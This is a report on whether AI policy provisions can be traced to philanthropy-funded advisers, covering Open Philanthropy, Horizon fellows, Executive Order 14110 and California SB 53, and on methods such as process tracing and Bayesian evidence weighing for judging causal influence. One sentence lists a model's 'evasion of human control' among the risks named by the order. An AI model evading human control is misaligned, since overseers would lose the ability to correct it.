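# Which AI policy provisions can be traced to philanthropy-funded staff and advisers

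## The funders, the people and the provisions in question

Since 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and several American states have made their first policies aimed at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Some people who advised on these policies, or held temporary posts in the offices that drafted them, worked for organisations that get much of their money from philanthropies concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Critics say these people wrote the rules. The people and their funders say they supplied scarce expertise to officials who made the decisions.

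It helps to trace influence on AI policy clause by clause. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued by President Joe Biden, covered union bargaining, civil rights, privacy and skilled immigration as well as the dangers of large models, so there is no single answer to who caused the whole order, though there might be one for its requirement to report large training runs. This report uses "provision" to mean a single operative clause of that sort in an order, a law or an institute's mandate.

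### The main funder and its reasons

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, is much larger than the other grantmakers in this field. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) said it changed its name because it wanted to serve more donors, and that it had helped the couple give over $4 billion. Tuna and Moskovitz still provide most of its money.

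The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grantmakers, estimates that Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in public AI safety grants in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises other donors, directed some $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, about $35 million. On these rough figures, which count some money twice, Coefficient Giving accounts for around 70% of the funding.

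The funder sees a market failure in AI safety. A company that advances AI benefits immediately, while the risks are uncertain and more distant and fall mostly on other people, so companies spend too little on safety and leave a gap for philanthropy. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, and Oehlsen name the dangers that worry them most: the use of AI to design biological weapons or entrench authoritarian rule, the loss of human control over AI agents, and change too fast for institutions to absorb. They add that governments cannot manage such risks unless they have qualified staff and can see what the companies are doing, which is why the funder also supports policy work.

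For years Open Philanthropy did not know which AI policies it wanted. Berger and Oehlsen quote Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its AI governance grants, wondering in 2020 whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it. Open Philanthropy therefore funded academic research, new institutions and training. This complicates tracing provisions to its funding, because many of the early grants supported people's careers, and any provisions those people worked on came years later, if at all. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had clearer policy preferences. Berger and Oehlsen list California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, among the proposals they find valuable, but say Open Philanthropy funded only some of the work on that list.

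The donor base may soon widen. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Much of that money would belong to employees of AI companies, which would make the already disputed line between safety philanthropy and industry money harder to draw.

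### The recipients

Six organisations recur in accounts of these policies, and they do not share one set of donors.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank founded in 2019, relied most heavily on Open Philanthropy. The foundation supplied almost all of CSET's money in its first years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). RAND is a much older and larger research institute that earns most of its income from US government agencies. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists RAND among the think tanks the funder supported for work on AI security. People are safety-funded if a substantial part of their salary, employer's budget or project budget comes from a philanthropy that works on catastrophic AI risk. Nearly everyone at CSET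 met this definition in 2021, but a RAND employee meets it only if a grant from such a philanthropy paid for that person's work.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits specialists in AI and biosecurity and places them in Washington. Open Philanthropy funded its launch in 2022. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports more than 50 placements in the House, the Senate, and departments including State and Commerce. Some placements are in think tanks such as Brookings, so being a Horizon fellow does not by itself mean that someone took part in drafting a rule.

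The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It received general support from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. Its advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53.

Encode, formerly Encode Justice, is an advocacy group that Sneha Revanur founded at 15. On its website, Encode thanks the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others, and states that it takes no corporate money. The last two funders work on catastrophic AI risk. The list gives only examples, so Open Philanthropy's absence from it proves little. OpenAI, which has speculated about other backers, served subpoenas on Encode and its lawyer Nathan Calvin in 2025, and an OpenAI executive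 said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial rivals, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). In a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin denied that Elon Musk funds the group.

The visible link between Open Philanthropy and the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, is Nick Beckstead, a former Open Philanthropy programme officer. *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*, from Steyer's campaign, quotes him as the project's co-founder and chief executive. His earlier job does not establish a funding tie, which would need a record of a payment.

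### Three positions

How much a person could do to a provision, and what trace the work would leave, depends on where that person sat.

Some fellows work in a federal agency or congressional office, under a supervisor there, while a university or nonprofit remains their employer. One legal route for this is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets federal agencies borrow specialists. Ben Buchanan went from Georgetown's CSET to the Biden White House on an IPA assignment. Georgetown continued to pay him, and the government reimbursed the university every month, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained. Fellows can draft text and brief superiors but have no authority to adopt policy.

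An official who used to work for a grantee has only a past tie to the funder, but may have far more power than currently funded staff. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. He then became chief executive of RAND, another grantee. The worry in such cases is less about instructions from a former employer than about the outlook and contacts an official brings to the job.

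Outside advisers and bill sponsors hold no public post. They write memos, testify, comment on drafts and sometimes hand over draft language. California has a formal sponsor role for outside organisations that back a bill, and their names appear in the official analyses. The legislator who carries the bill is its author. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly lists three sponsors of SB 53: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, an economic-policy group with roots outside AI safety.

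People move between these positions, so each person's label has to match the position they held when a provision took shape. Matheny directed a grantee in 2020, was a White House official in 2021, and was an outside adviser by the time Biden signed his order in October 2023.

### Orders, statutes, rules and mandates

The provisions also differ in legal form, and the form decides who can undo them.

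An executive order is a president's direction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14110 through another order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. An order can impose duties on companies only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110.

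A statute lasts until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. A state statute can also be preempted, meaning that federal law on the same subject displaces it. Trump called for a national framework in a December 2025 order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, but Congress could override one. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a House discussion draft that would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and, in exchange, preempt many state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that by the start of December 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two presenters, was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would preempt only state laws weaker than its own terms.

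Agency rules fall in between. A US agency makes rules under powers Congress has given it, and it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, both to issue a rule and to withdraw one. Export controls on advanced chips are also agency rules, but the Commerce Department can usually issue and change them without first publishing a proposal and taking comments.

The mandates of the UK and US AI safety institutes are less secure. UK ministers and a US commerce secretary set up the institutes inside existing departments, and their successors can rename them, change their tasks or shrink their budgets without a vote on the institute itself. Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model. The US institute, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before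 and after release.

The table lists the main provisions. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which a rule applies to a model. Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and evasion of human control.

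| Provision | Date | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Developers of dual-use foundation models tell the federal government about training, security of the model and safety-test results; interim threshold of 10^26 operations | Void since Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | The institute tests advanced models and researches their risks; companies give access voluntarily | Operating as the AI Security Institute since February 2025 |
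| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | The institute, within NIST, writes guidance and tests models under voluntary agreements | Operating as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Developers of the costliest models would have had to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut a model down | Never law; the governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
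| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework; frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state; fines of up to $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Large developers maintain safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 legislative session | Safety duties for developers of frontier models | State measure; preemption bills pending in Congress |
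| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Agencies design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | In force; companies may decline |

Both executive orders seek an early look at powerful models, but Biden's made this a duty, while Trump's offered a voluntary arrangement. Trump's order, the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), also bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. SB 53 became milder as it moved through the legislature. A later analysis for the California State Assembly records a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and lighter duties for frontier developers that make less than $500 million.

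### The dispute

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the critics' charge in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He wrote that there were reasonable concerns that AI fellows on IPA assignments were shaping policy for their organisations' funders "and not the American people", and that large AI companies were using the arrangement to pursue an anticompetitive agenda from inside the administration. He named Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 and in 2025 transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth some $500 million, to his charity. The charge could be true even if nobody took orders. If one donor pays for most of the specialists in a subject, officials who look for advice will mostly meet people whom that donor chose, and will not hear other views. In September 2026 the attack broadened. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent'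 groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made the case against groups that warn the public about AI, and The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleged a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. Trump officials criticised effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reasoning and evidence to work out how to do the most good, and from which much of AI safety philanthropy grew. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that a Pentagon under-secretary called its ideology "dangerous".

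The funders and the people they pay answer that the government lacked knowledge and had few ways to acquire it. Fewer than one in a hundred new AI PhDs enter government, according to Founders Pledge, which also quotes Cruz himself saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Berger and Oehlsen deny that their grantees follow a party line. They say they fund researchers who disagree with them and with one another, including two groups whose papers gave opposing evidence on whether language models help people make pathogens, and that they often find regulation of smaller harms too restrictive. They also say their opponents are well funded. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, though that sum includes money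 from Anthropic, which backed SB 53. Supporters of the fellowships point out that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so shared opinions don't prove that donors direct the fellows. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Congress passed the IPA to bring technical academics into government and that Trump has also used it to hire AI experts.

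## How to test whether someone caused a provision

Cruz's worry and Buchanan's reply could both be right. An adviser who answers only to the president can still be the reason a clause exists, while one paid by a philanthropy's grantee can sit in every drafting meeting and change nothing. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs a precise claim about the clause and evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false.

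### What counts as a difference

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, a review of how political scientists study lobbying, Dür (2008) treats influence as a causal link between what an actor wants and what policymakers decide. For a single provision, this means comparing the text officials adopted with the text they would have adopted without a particular person's involvement. The gap between the two is that person's counterfactual difference. Without the person, the provision might not exist, it might read differently (with a higher compute threshold or a smaller fine, for example), or officials might have adopted the same words later.

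An adviser can have a large effect by bringing a provision forward, even if officials would eventually have written the same clause unaided. Biden's reporting duty stood for less than fifteen months, so an adviser whose work brought it forward by a year would account for most of the time it existed.

The alternative also has to be realistic. A White House office that could not borrow one specialist would probably have borrowed another, who might have proposed the same clause.

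Dür points out that a group that fails to move a policy its way may still have prevented something worse by countering groups that lobbied in the opposite direction. For example, if SB 53's maximum fine would have disappeared without the bill's sponsors, they made a difference to it, even though the cut in the maximum looks like a loss for anyone who wanted strict penalties.

### A ladder of claims

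Arguments about funded advisers often run together five claims, which get stronger from the first to the last:

1. **Funding tie.** A philanthropy paid the person or the person's employer. Grant databases, tax filings and payroll records can establish this.
2. **Access.** The person could reach the officials who wrote the provision, through a post in their office, a meeting or a call. The evidence is in staff lists, calendars and visitor logs.
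3. **Documented input.** The person proposed, drafted or edited the provision before officials adopted it. Showing this takes dated memos, marked-up drafts or testimony from the time.
4. **Adoption.** Officials put the substance of the proposal into the final text, which an investigator can check by comparing the two documents.
5. **Difference.** Without the person, the provision would be absent, different or later. This takes evidence about what officials would otherwise have done.

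Evidence for one claim about influence is weak evidence for the next. A funding tie does not show that someone took part in policy discussions, and money does not reliably buy results. According to Dür's summary of an American study of 98 lobbying issues, a group's financial resources only weakly predicted its success. A calendar entry shows that two people met, but usually not what they discussed. Officials who ask for comments may receive hundreds of proposals and use few of them. They may adopt a proposal they had already planned, or one that several other people had also sent in.

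A series of steps can be unlikely as a whole even if each step is likely. If each of the four steps up from a funding tie has a probability of 0.8, given that the steps below it hold, the probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A critic who points to a grant and then to a clause the funder liked has evidence for the first claim and for something resembling the fourth, but not for the second and third.

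People can also have influence without leaving evidence at every step. Advice given by telephone produces no memo. Officials sometimes anticipate a powerful group's demands and write them into a policy unasked. Dür thinks the European Commission probably does this for farm lobbies when it plans agricultural reforms, and officials may do the same for companies that train frontier models. Missing evidence at one step therefore weakens a claim more when a record would be likely if the claim were true.

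### Four tests of a causal story

Process tracing is the usual method for causal questions about a single case. The investigator writes down the proposed causal explanation and the alternatives, works out what evidence each would leave, and looks for it. World Bank evaluators recommend it for knowledge work and institution building, which are hard to quantify and resemble much of what AI safety philanthropies fund.

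*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts evidence into four tests. The tests differ in whether a true explanation must pass and whether passing is enough to accept it. The examples in the table are invented and concern an adviser who supposedly caused a reporting clause.

| Test | Invented example | If the story passes | If the story fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The adviser met the drafting team the week before the clause first appeared | Slightly more plausible; rivals barely weaker | Slightly less plausible |
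| Hoop | She proposed the clause before it first appeared in an official draft | Still in the running; rivals somewhat weaker | Ruled out |
| Smoking gun | A drafter's email tells colleagues that the team had planned no such clause and is adding hers | Strongly supported; rivals much weaker | Weaker but still possible |
| Doubly decisive | A complete file of proposals shows that only hers contained the clause, and a decision memo records that officials would otherwise have left it out | Confirmed; rivals ruled out | Ruled out |

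BetterEvaluation, an online library of evaluation methods, notes that evaluators rarely have doubly decisive evidence. Collier recommends combining weaker tests until only one explanation is left. He illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer dies of a blow to the head. Holmes rules out two human suspects with hoop tests, and a few straws in the wind are then enough to conclude that the horse killed him. The method works only if the list of suspects is complete. Career officials, other agencies, companies, academics, foreign governments and rival advisers could all have suggested a clause in an executive order.

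The same clue can also be a stronger or weaker test depending on what the investigator assumes. In Collier's example, a murder suspect's timid appearance either rules him out or merely makes him a less likely culprit, depending on whether a timid man could commit so savage a murder. Similarly, a policy memo written a month after the first official draft of a clause rules out the memo's author as the source of the clause, unless she had already suggested it in conversation.

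Process tracers also disagree about how much evidence is enough. Dür discusses a well-known study by Maria Green Cowles, who credited a group of leading industrialists with helping to bring about the Single European Act, the 1980s treaty that relaunched European integration. She relied on the group's access to decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing of its campaign. These are good evidence that the group had access and that decision-makers adopted its ideas. But all three would also appear if governments were already moving in that direction and welcomed the industrialists' support, so showing that the group made a difference requires further evidence.

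Dür's main worry is that process tracing will underestimate influence, above all where lobbying happens in private. Investigators rarely find evidence for every link in the chain, and a strict one may conclude from a gap in the record that nobody had any influence. This affects comparisons between governments. California publishes successive versions of its bills and names their sponsors, whereas the White House drafts executive orders in private. An investigator who applies the same strict standard to both will find more outside influence in California, whether or not there was more.

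### Putting numbers on the evidence

The four labels describe differences of degree, so some methodologists prefer to work with probabilities directly. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, use the odds form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. The prior odds are those the investigator gave the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are those she should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the rival is true. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

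In this invented example, an investigator is testing whether an adviser to a government department caused an order to include a reporting clause. Before looking at any documents, the investigator gives this a probability of 0.30, so the prior odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43.

She then finds a private draft by the adviser that matches the final text. She judges that such a draft would turn up with probability 0.6 if the adviser made the difference and 0.1 if not. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises the odds to 0.43 × 6 = 2.57 and the probability to 2.57 / 3.57 = 0.72.

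Next she learns that the leading companies had already promised to do what the clause requires. That gives officials another source for the idea and a reason to expect little resistance. She puts the probability of this finding at 0.2 if the adviser made the difference and 0.6 if the adviser did not, a ratio of one third. The odds that the adviser made the difference fall to 0.86, a probability of about 0.46, which is still higher than at the start.

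The order of the discoveries does not affect the result. If the investigator had learned of the promises first, her probability would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.125 and then risen to the same 0.46.

Multiplying the two ratios is legitimate only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis. That is, once the investigator assumes that the adviser did or did not make the difference, learning about the promises must not change how likely the matching draft is. This could easily be false. If the adviser and the officials both copied the wording of the companies' promises, for example, a match is quite likely even if she made no difference. Suppose that, given the promises, the probability of a match without her influence is 0.3 instead of 0.1, while the probability with it stays at 0.6. The draft's ratio drops from 6 to 2, and the final probability drops from 0.46 to 0.22.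 Anyone who uses matching text as evidence of influence therefore has to check whether the texts share a source.

Fairfield and Charman advise investigators to compare the claim with specific rival explanations, because "she made no difference" covers many possibilities. Officials may have written the clause themselves, another adviser may have supplied it, or the companies' promises may have prompted it, and the probability of finding a matching draft differs in each case. They also admit that the numbers in qualitative work are partly arbitrary. One remedy is to publish the likelihood ratios and let readers start from their own priors. In the invented case, if the two findings are independent, their combined ratio is 2. A critic who began at 0.60 would end at 0.75, and a defender who began at 0.10 would end at 0.18. The evidence would raise both estimates but is too weak to make the two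 agree.

Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, a logarithmic scale, and suggest treating about 30 decibels, or a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as decisive. The adviser's matching draft, with a ratio of 6 to 1, provides less than 8 decibels. By that standard, most documents about how a policy was made are suggestive at best, and a strong conclusion needs several that independently support it.

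Few people have applied this method to a real policy. Fairfield and Charman did so for a 2005 Chilean tax reform. They weighed one explanation against three rivals using six pieces of evidence, then varied the priors and likelihood ratios to see how much the answer changed. The exercise may be more useful for showing where people disagree than for its final figure. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of the pair's later book, Bennett (2022) repeats a colleague's remark that Bayesian analysis exposes judgments researchers already had to make.

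### Contribution analysis

Evaluators of public programmes often ask the more modest question of whether a programme helped. John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed contribution analysis to answer it and summarised the method in a 2008 brief for the ILAC initiative, which works on agricultural research. The evaluator starts with the programme's theory of change, which explains how its activities should lead to the result. She may infer that the programme contributed if four conditions hold: the theory is plausible and at least some of the key players agree on it, the activities took place, the expected chain of results occurred, and she has assessed other influences and either found them minor or acknowledged their share.

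Mayne distinguishes three depths of analysis that are useful for evaluating fellowships. At the shallowest, the evaluator confirms that the programme delivered its outputs, for example by counting placed fellows, and relies on the theory of change for the rest. A deeper analysis looks for effects on people the programme deals with directly, such as the office that hosts a fellow. The deepest traces the causal chain to final outcomes, such as an enacted provision, where the programme has the least control and other causes have the most influence.

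The method tends to favour finding a contribution. The evaluator starts from the programme's own account of why it works and gathers most of her evidence about that account. Mayne concedes that primary research on outside factors is not realistic and recommends using available information and opinions instead. As a result, there is often less evidence about rival explanations than about the favoured one. Meeting the four conditions also doesn't show how much the programme contributed, since a fellow who fixed a definition may meet them as well as one who originated the whole clause.

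Evaluators also vary in how they use contribution analysis. Christian Aid (2015) used it to evaluate its governance work in Kenya and wrote a guide for staff working on other results that are hard to measure. The World Bank's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* reports uncertainty about which claims the method can support, and the bank's evaluators found that they had used it too little or inconsistently. The consultancy Itad (2019) proposes combining it with Bayesian updating. Evaluators would then have to state how likely each piece of evidence would be without the programme, which is where contribution analysis is weakest.

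### Comparing what a group wanted with what it got

Researchers who measure preference attainment compare what each group wanted with what the government decided, without examining the process in between. They treat a small distance as a sign of influence. Vannoni writes in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* that the literature has recently converged on this approach. It can detect influence exerted in secret, and because it can be applied to many cases at once, chance errors may cancel out.

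According to Dür, Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz studied 15 European Commission proposals and measured how much closer each national government's final stance was to a group's position than its first stance had been. Suppose a group wants a fine of $10 million, a ministry first proposes $2 million, and the government settles on $5 million. The gap has shrunk from $8 million to $5 million, so the group scores $3 million.

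The result can depend on the starting point used for comparison. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that estimates of success differ depending on whether researchers account for the reversion point, meaning what would apply if no new policy passed. Suppose a sponsor of SB 53 wanted the $10 million maximum fine in an earlier version of the bill. The final maximum of $1 million is $9 million less than the sponsor wanted, but it is a gain compared with having no law.

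Dür expects that comparing a group's preferences with the final law will overestimate its influence, because a group can get what it wanted without having caused it. Officials may have agreed all along, public opinion may have been on the group's side, or a stronger ally may have secured the result. This is a serious problem for AI safety, where Open Philanthropy settled on many of its policy preferences late. If a funder endorses a bill that its grantees and many others already favour, its preferences will almost automatically match the law.

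The method can also miss influence when a group helps put a sympathetic person in office. That official agrees with the group from the first day, so a researcher who counts only changes of position will find no influence. Officials who used to work for a grantee are the obvious example.

Process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, so Dür recommends using them together. Agreement between the two is reassuring, but he offers no general rule for deciding which to believe when they conflict. Larger studies of staff across many offices could help estimate average influence, but they would be of little help in determining who caused a particular clause.

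### Several causes for one clause

The discussion so far has assumed that explanations compete, but in policymaking several are often true together. A *2019 Addendum* to Collier's article adopts a scheme by the political scientist Sherry Zaks in which rival explanations may exclude each other, overlap or coincide. Fairfield and Charman treat each combination of explanations as a separate hypothesis. For the invented clause, one hypothesis would be that the adviser was mainly responsible, a second that the companies' promises were, and a third that she persuaded officials to turn the promises into a legal duty.

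Duplicate causes are harder to test because the simple counterfactual test fails. Suppose two advisers separately send officials the same clause, and either memo would have been enough. The clause would survive the removal of either adviser alone but not of both, so neither made a counterfactual difference. It makes sense to remove them together, but the result then depends on whom the investigator puts in the group. If one philanthropy paid for both advisers, its money made the difference although neither adviser did. If a philanthropy paid for one and a company for the other, removing the philanthropy's money would not have changed the outcome.

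Several advisers with the same funder may push for a clause when any one of them would have been enough to get it passed. This could easily happen in AI policy, given how much of the money comes from one grantmaker. One of these advisers may truthfully say that the clause would have passed without her, and readers may wrongly conclude that her funder did not matter. Critics may also overstate the funder's influence by listing five grantees who recommended a clause as though each added to that influence, when one would have sufficed.

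The opposite situation arises when every cause is necessary. In a later brief that BetterEvaluation summarises, Mayne describes a programme as one necessary part of a package of causes that only together produce the result. A state law may need an outside group to draft it, a legislator to carry it and a governor to sign it. Each can truthfully say that the law would not exist without them. If each claims the whole law, the claims add up to 300%. The claims are consistent, but they are not shares of a whole, so adding them is meaningless. A funder who backed three sponsors of a bill and totalled the victories in their annual reports would count one law three times. Giving each a third of the credit fixes the total but does not measure anyone's effect, since the law would not exist if any one of the three were removed.

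Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2011) that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation, though many organisations claim to have been decisive. They compare two American campaigns that each had years of work and a great deal of money behind them. The campaign for health care reform led to the Affordable Care Act, while the campaign for a cap-and-trade system to limit carbon emissions produced a bill that never reached the Senate floor. Luck may explain much of the difference. They therefore advise funders to judge whole portfolios over long periods, and to assess organisations' ability to adapt instead of crediting them with particular wins. This is reasonable advice for funders deciding where to give next, but it is little help to a citizen who wants to know who was behind a particular clause. It also relies on evaluators who have close,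 trusting relationships with the main players, and in a contested field such evaluators are seldom impartial.

### Who says who was influential

The easiest way to find out who influenced a provision is to use interviews and surveys. These can capture every kind of influence, including private conversations that leave no document, but they measure reputation for influence. People forget, and they turn loosely connected events into a coherent story. Experts may repeat the conclusions of earlier studies or the general belief that big companies always win. When Dür and a colleague studied European trade policy, campaign groups complained that business had all the influence, and business lobbyists complained about the campaign groups.

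People also distort their accounts to suit their interests. Advocacy groups have reason to exaggerate their influence when they report to members and donors, and to play it down when publicity might provoke an opposing lobby. Officials want the policy to look like the government's own decision. Rivals may inflate a group's importance to start a backlash. All of these motives are present in the dispute over AI policy. A grantee seeking renewed funding benefits from the claim that it caused a provision, and so does a critic who wants to discredit the provision by naming its sponsor, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

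Fairfield and Charman advise treating the statement itself as the evidence and considering how likely this person would be to make it under each hypothesis. In an invented example, an adviser claims credit for a clause in her report to her funder. She might write that with probability 0.9 if she caused the clause and 0.6 if she merely supported it, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. An official who had every reason to present the clause as the administration's own idea says in an interview that it came from her. If the probabilities of his saying so are 0.2 and 0.02, the ratio is 10, so his statement deserves much more weight than hers.

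## Grant and payroll records: who was paid by whom

Much of the public argument about funding ties goes back to a Politico article published on 13 October 2023, seventeen days before Biden signed his executive order on AI. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute. Cruz cited the article when he wrote to federal agencies in 2024.

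### The offices Politico named, and their replies

Bordelon drew on fellows' biographies on Horizon's website, grant pages, photographs, interviews and an apparently leaked email that its sender's employer confirmed. He found Horizon fellows working for the three senators who were leading work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted the government to license AI developers, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

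Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 show at least two fellows in the room, one from Rounds's office and one from Heinrich's, which is good evidence of access. The evidence that fellows shaped any text is weaker. An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" as part of the job, but this does not show what any particular fellow drafted.

Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator set policy and that the fellow always worked under senior aides. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was helping with the licensing plan, only that Blumenthal made his own decisions. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow, whom it had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research.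 Rounds's office did not reply. The replies do not show whether a fellow supplied any wording.

On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked this because the proposal was not final. Politico pointed out that Open Philanthropy made a large gift to RAND in the same month. But Alstott had evidently drafted the proposal and shown it to congressional staff by the 19th, so the gift probably did not prompt it, and the email is better evidence of Alstott's own views than of the gift's influence.

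Two specialists in government ethics objected to the fellowships regardless of what the fellows did. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not draft legislation on subjects where their backers stand to gain. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. Both were concerned about the funder's links to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board.

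Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected licensing to entrench the same companies. The charge that funders profit from the policy depends on which of them is right, which grant records cannot show.

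### How Horizon paid and chose its fellows

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, described the fellowship in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training and then talk to possible host offices. If a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays for one or two years of full-time work. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and junior fellows, mainly recent graduates, earned $70,000. Zwetsloot kept pay near government levels because he wanted people who would stay in public service afterwards.

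Open Philanthropy put almost $3 million into Horizon's 2022 class of fellows. Horizon had no legal entity at first, and Levine told Politico that its founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. He said that even then Open Philanthropy played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot said the same, and added that Horizon turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes.

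When Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer. Grantable, a site that compiles tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million (39%) of that. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors the filings do not name. If all of that also came from Moskovitz and Tuna, their share would exceed 85%. Horizon has other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but its fellows count as safety-funded at either share.

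It is less clear whether the programme selected for opinions. Both organisations denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. In a document that Politico found, last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also wrote that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. By October 2023, the sentence about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship. That sentence might have been an invitation to people who cared about the subject or a preference for people who agreed with the funder. A list of applicants, including those the programme rejected, would help to tell which.

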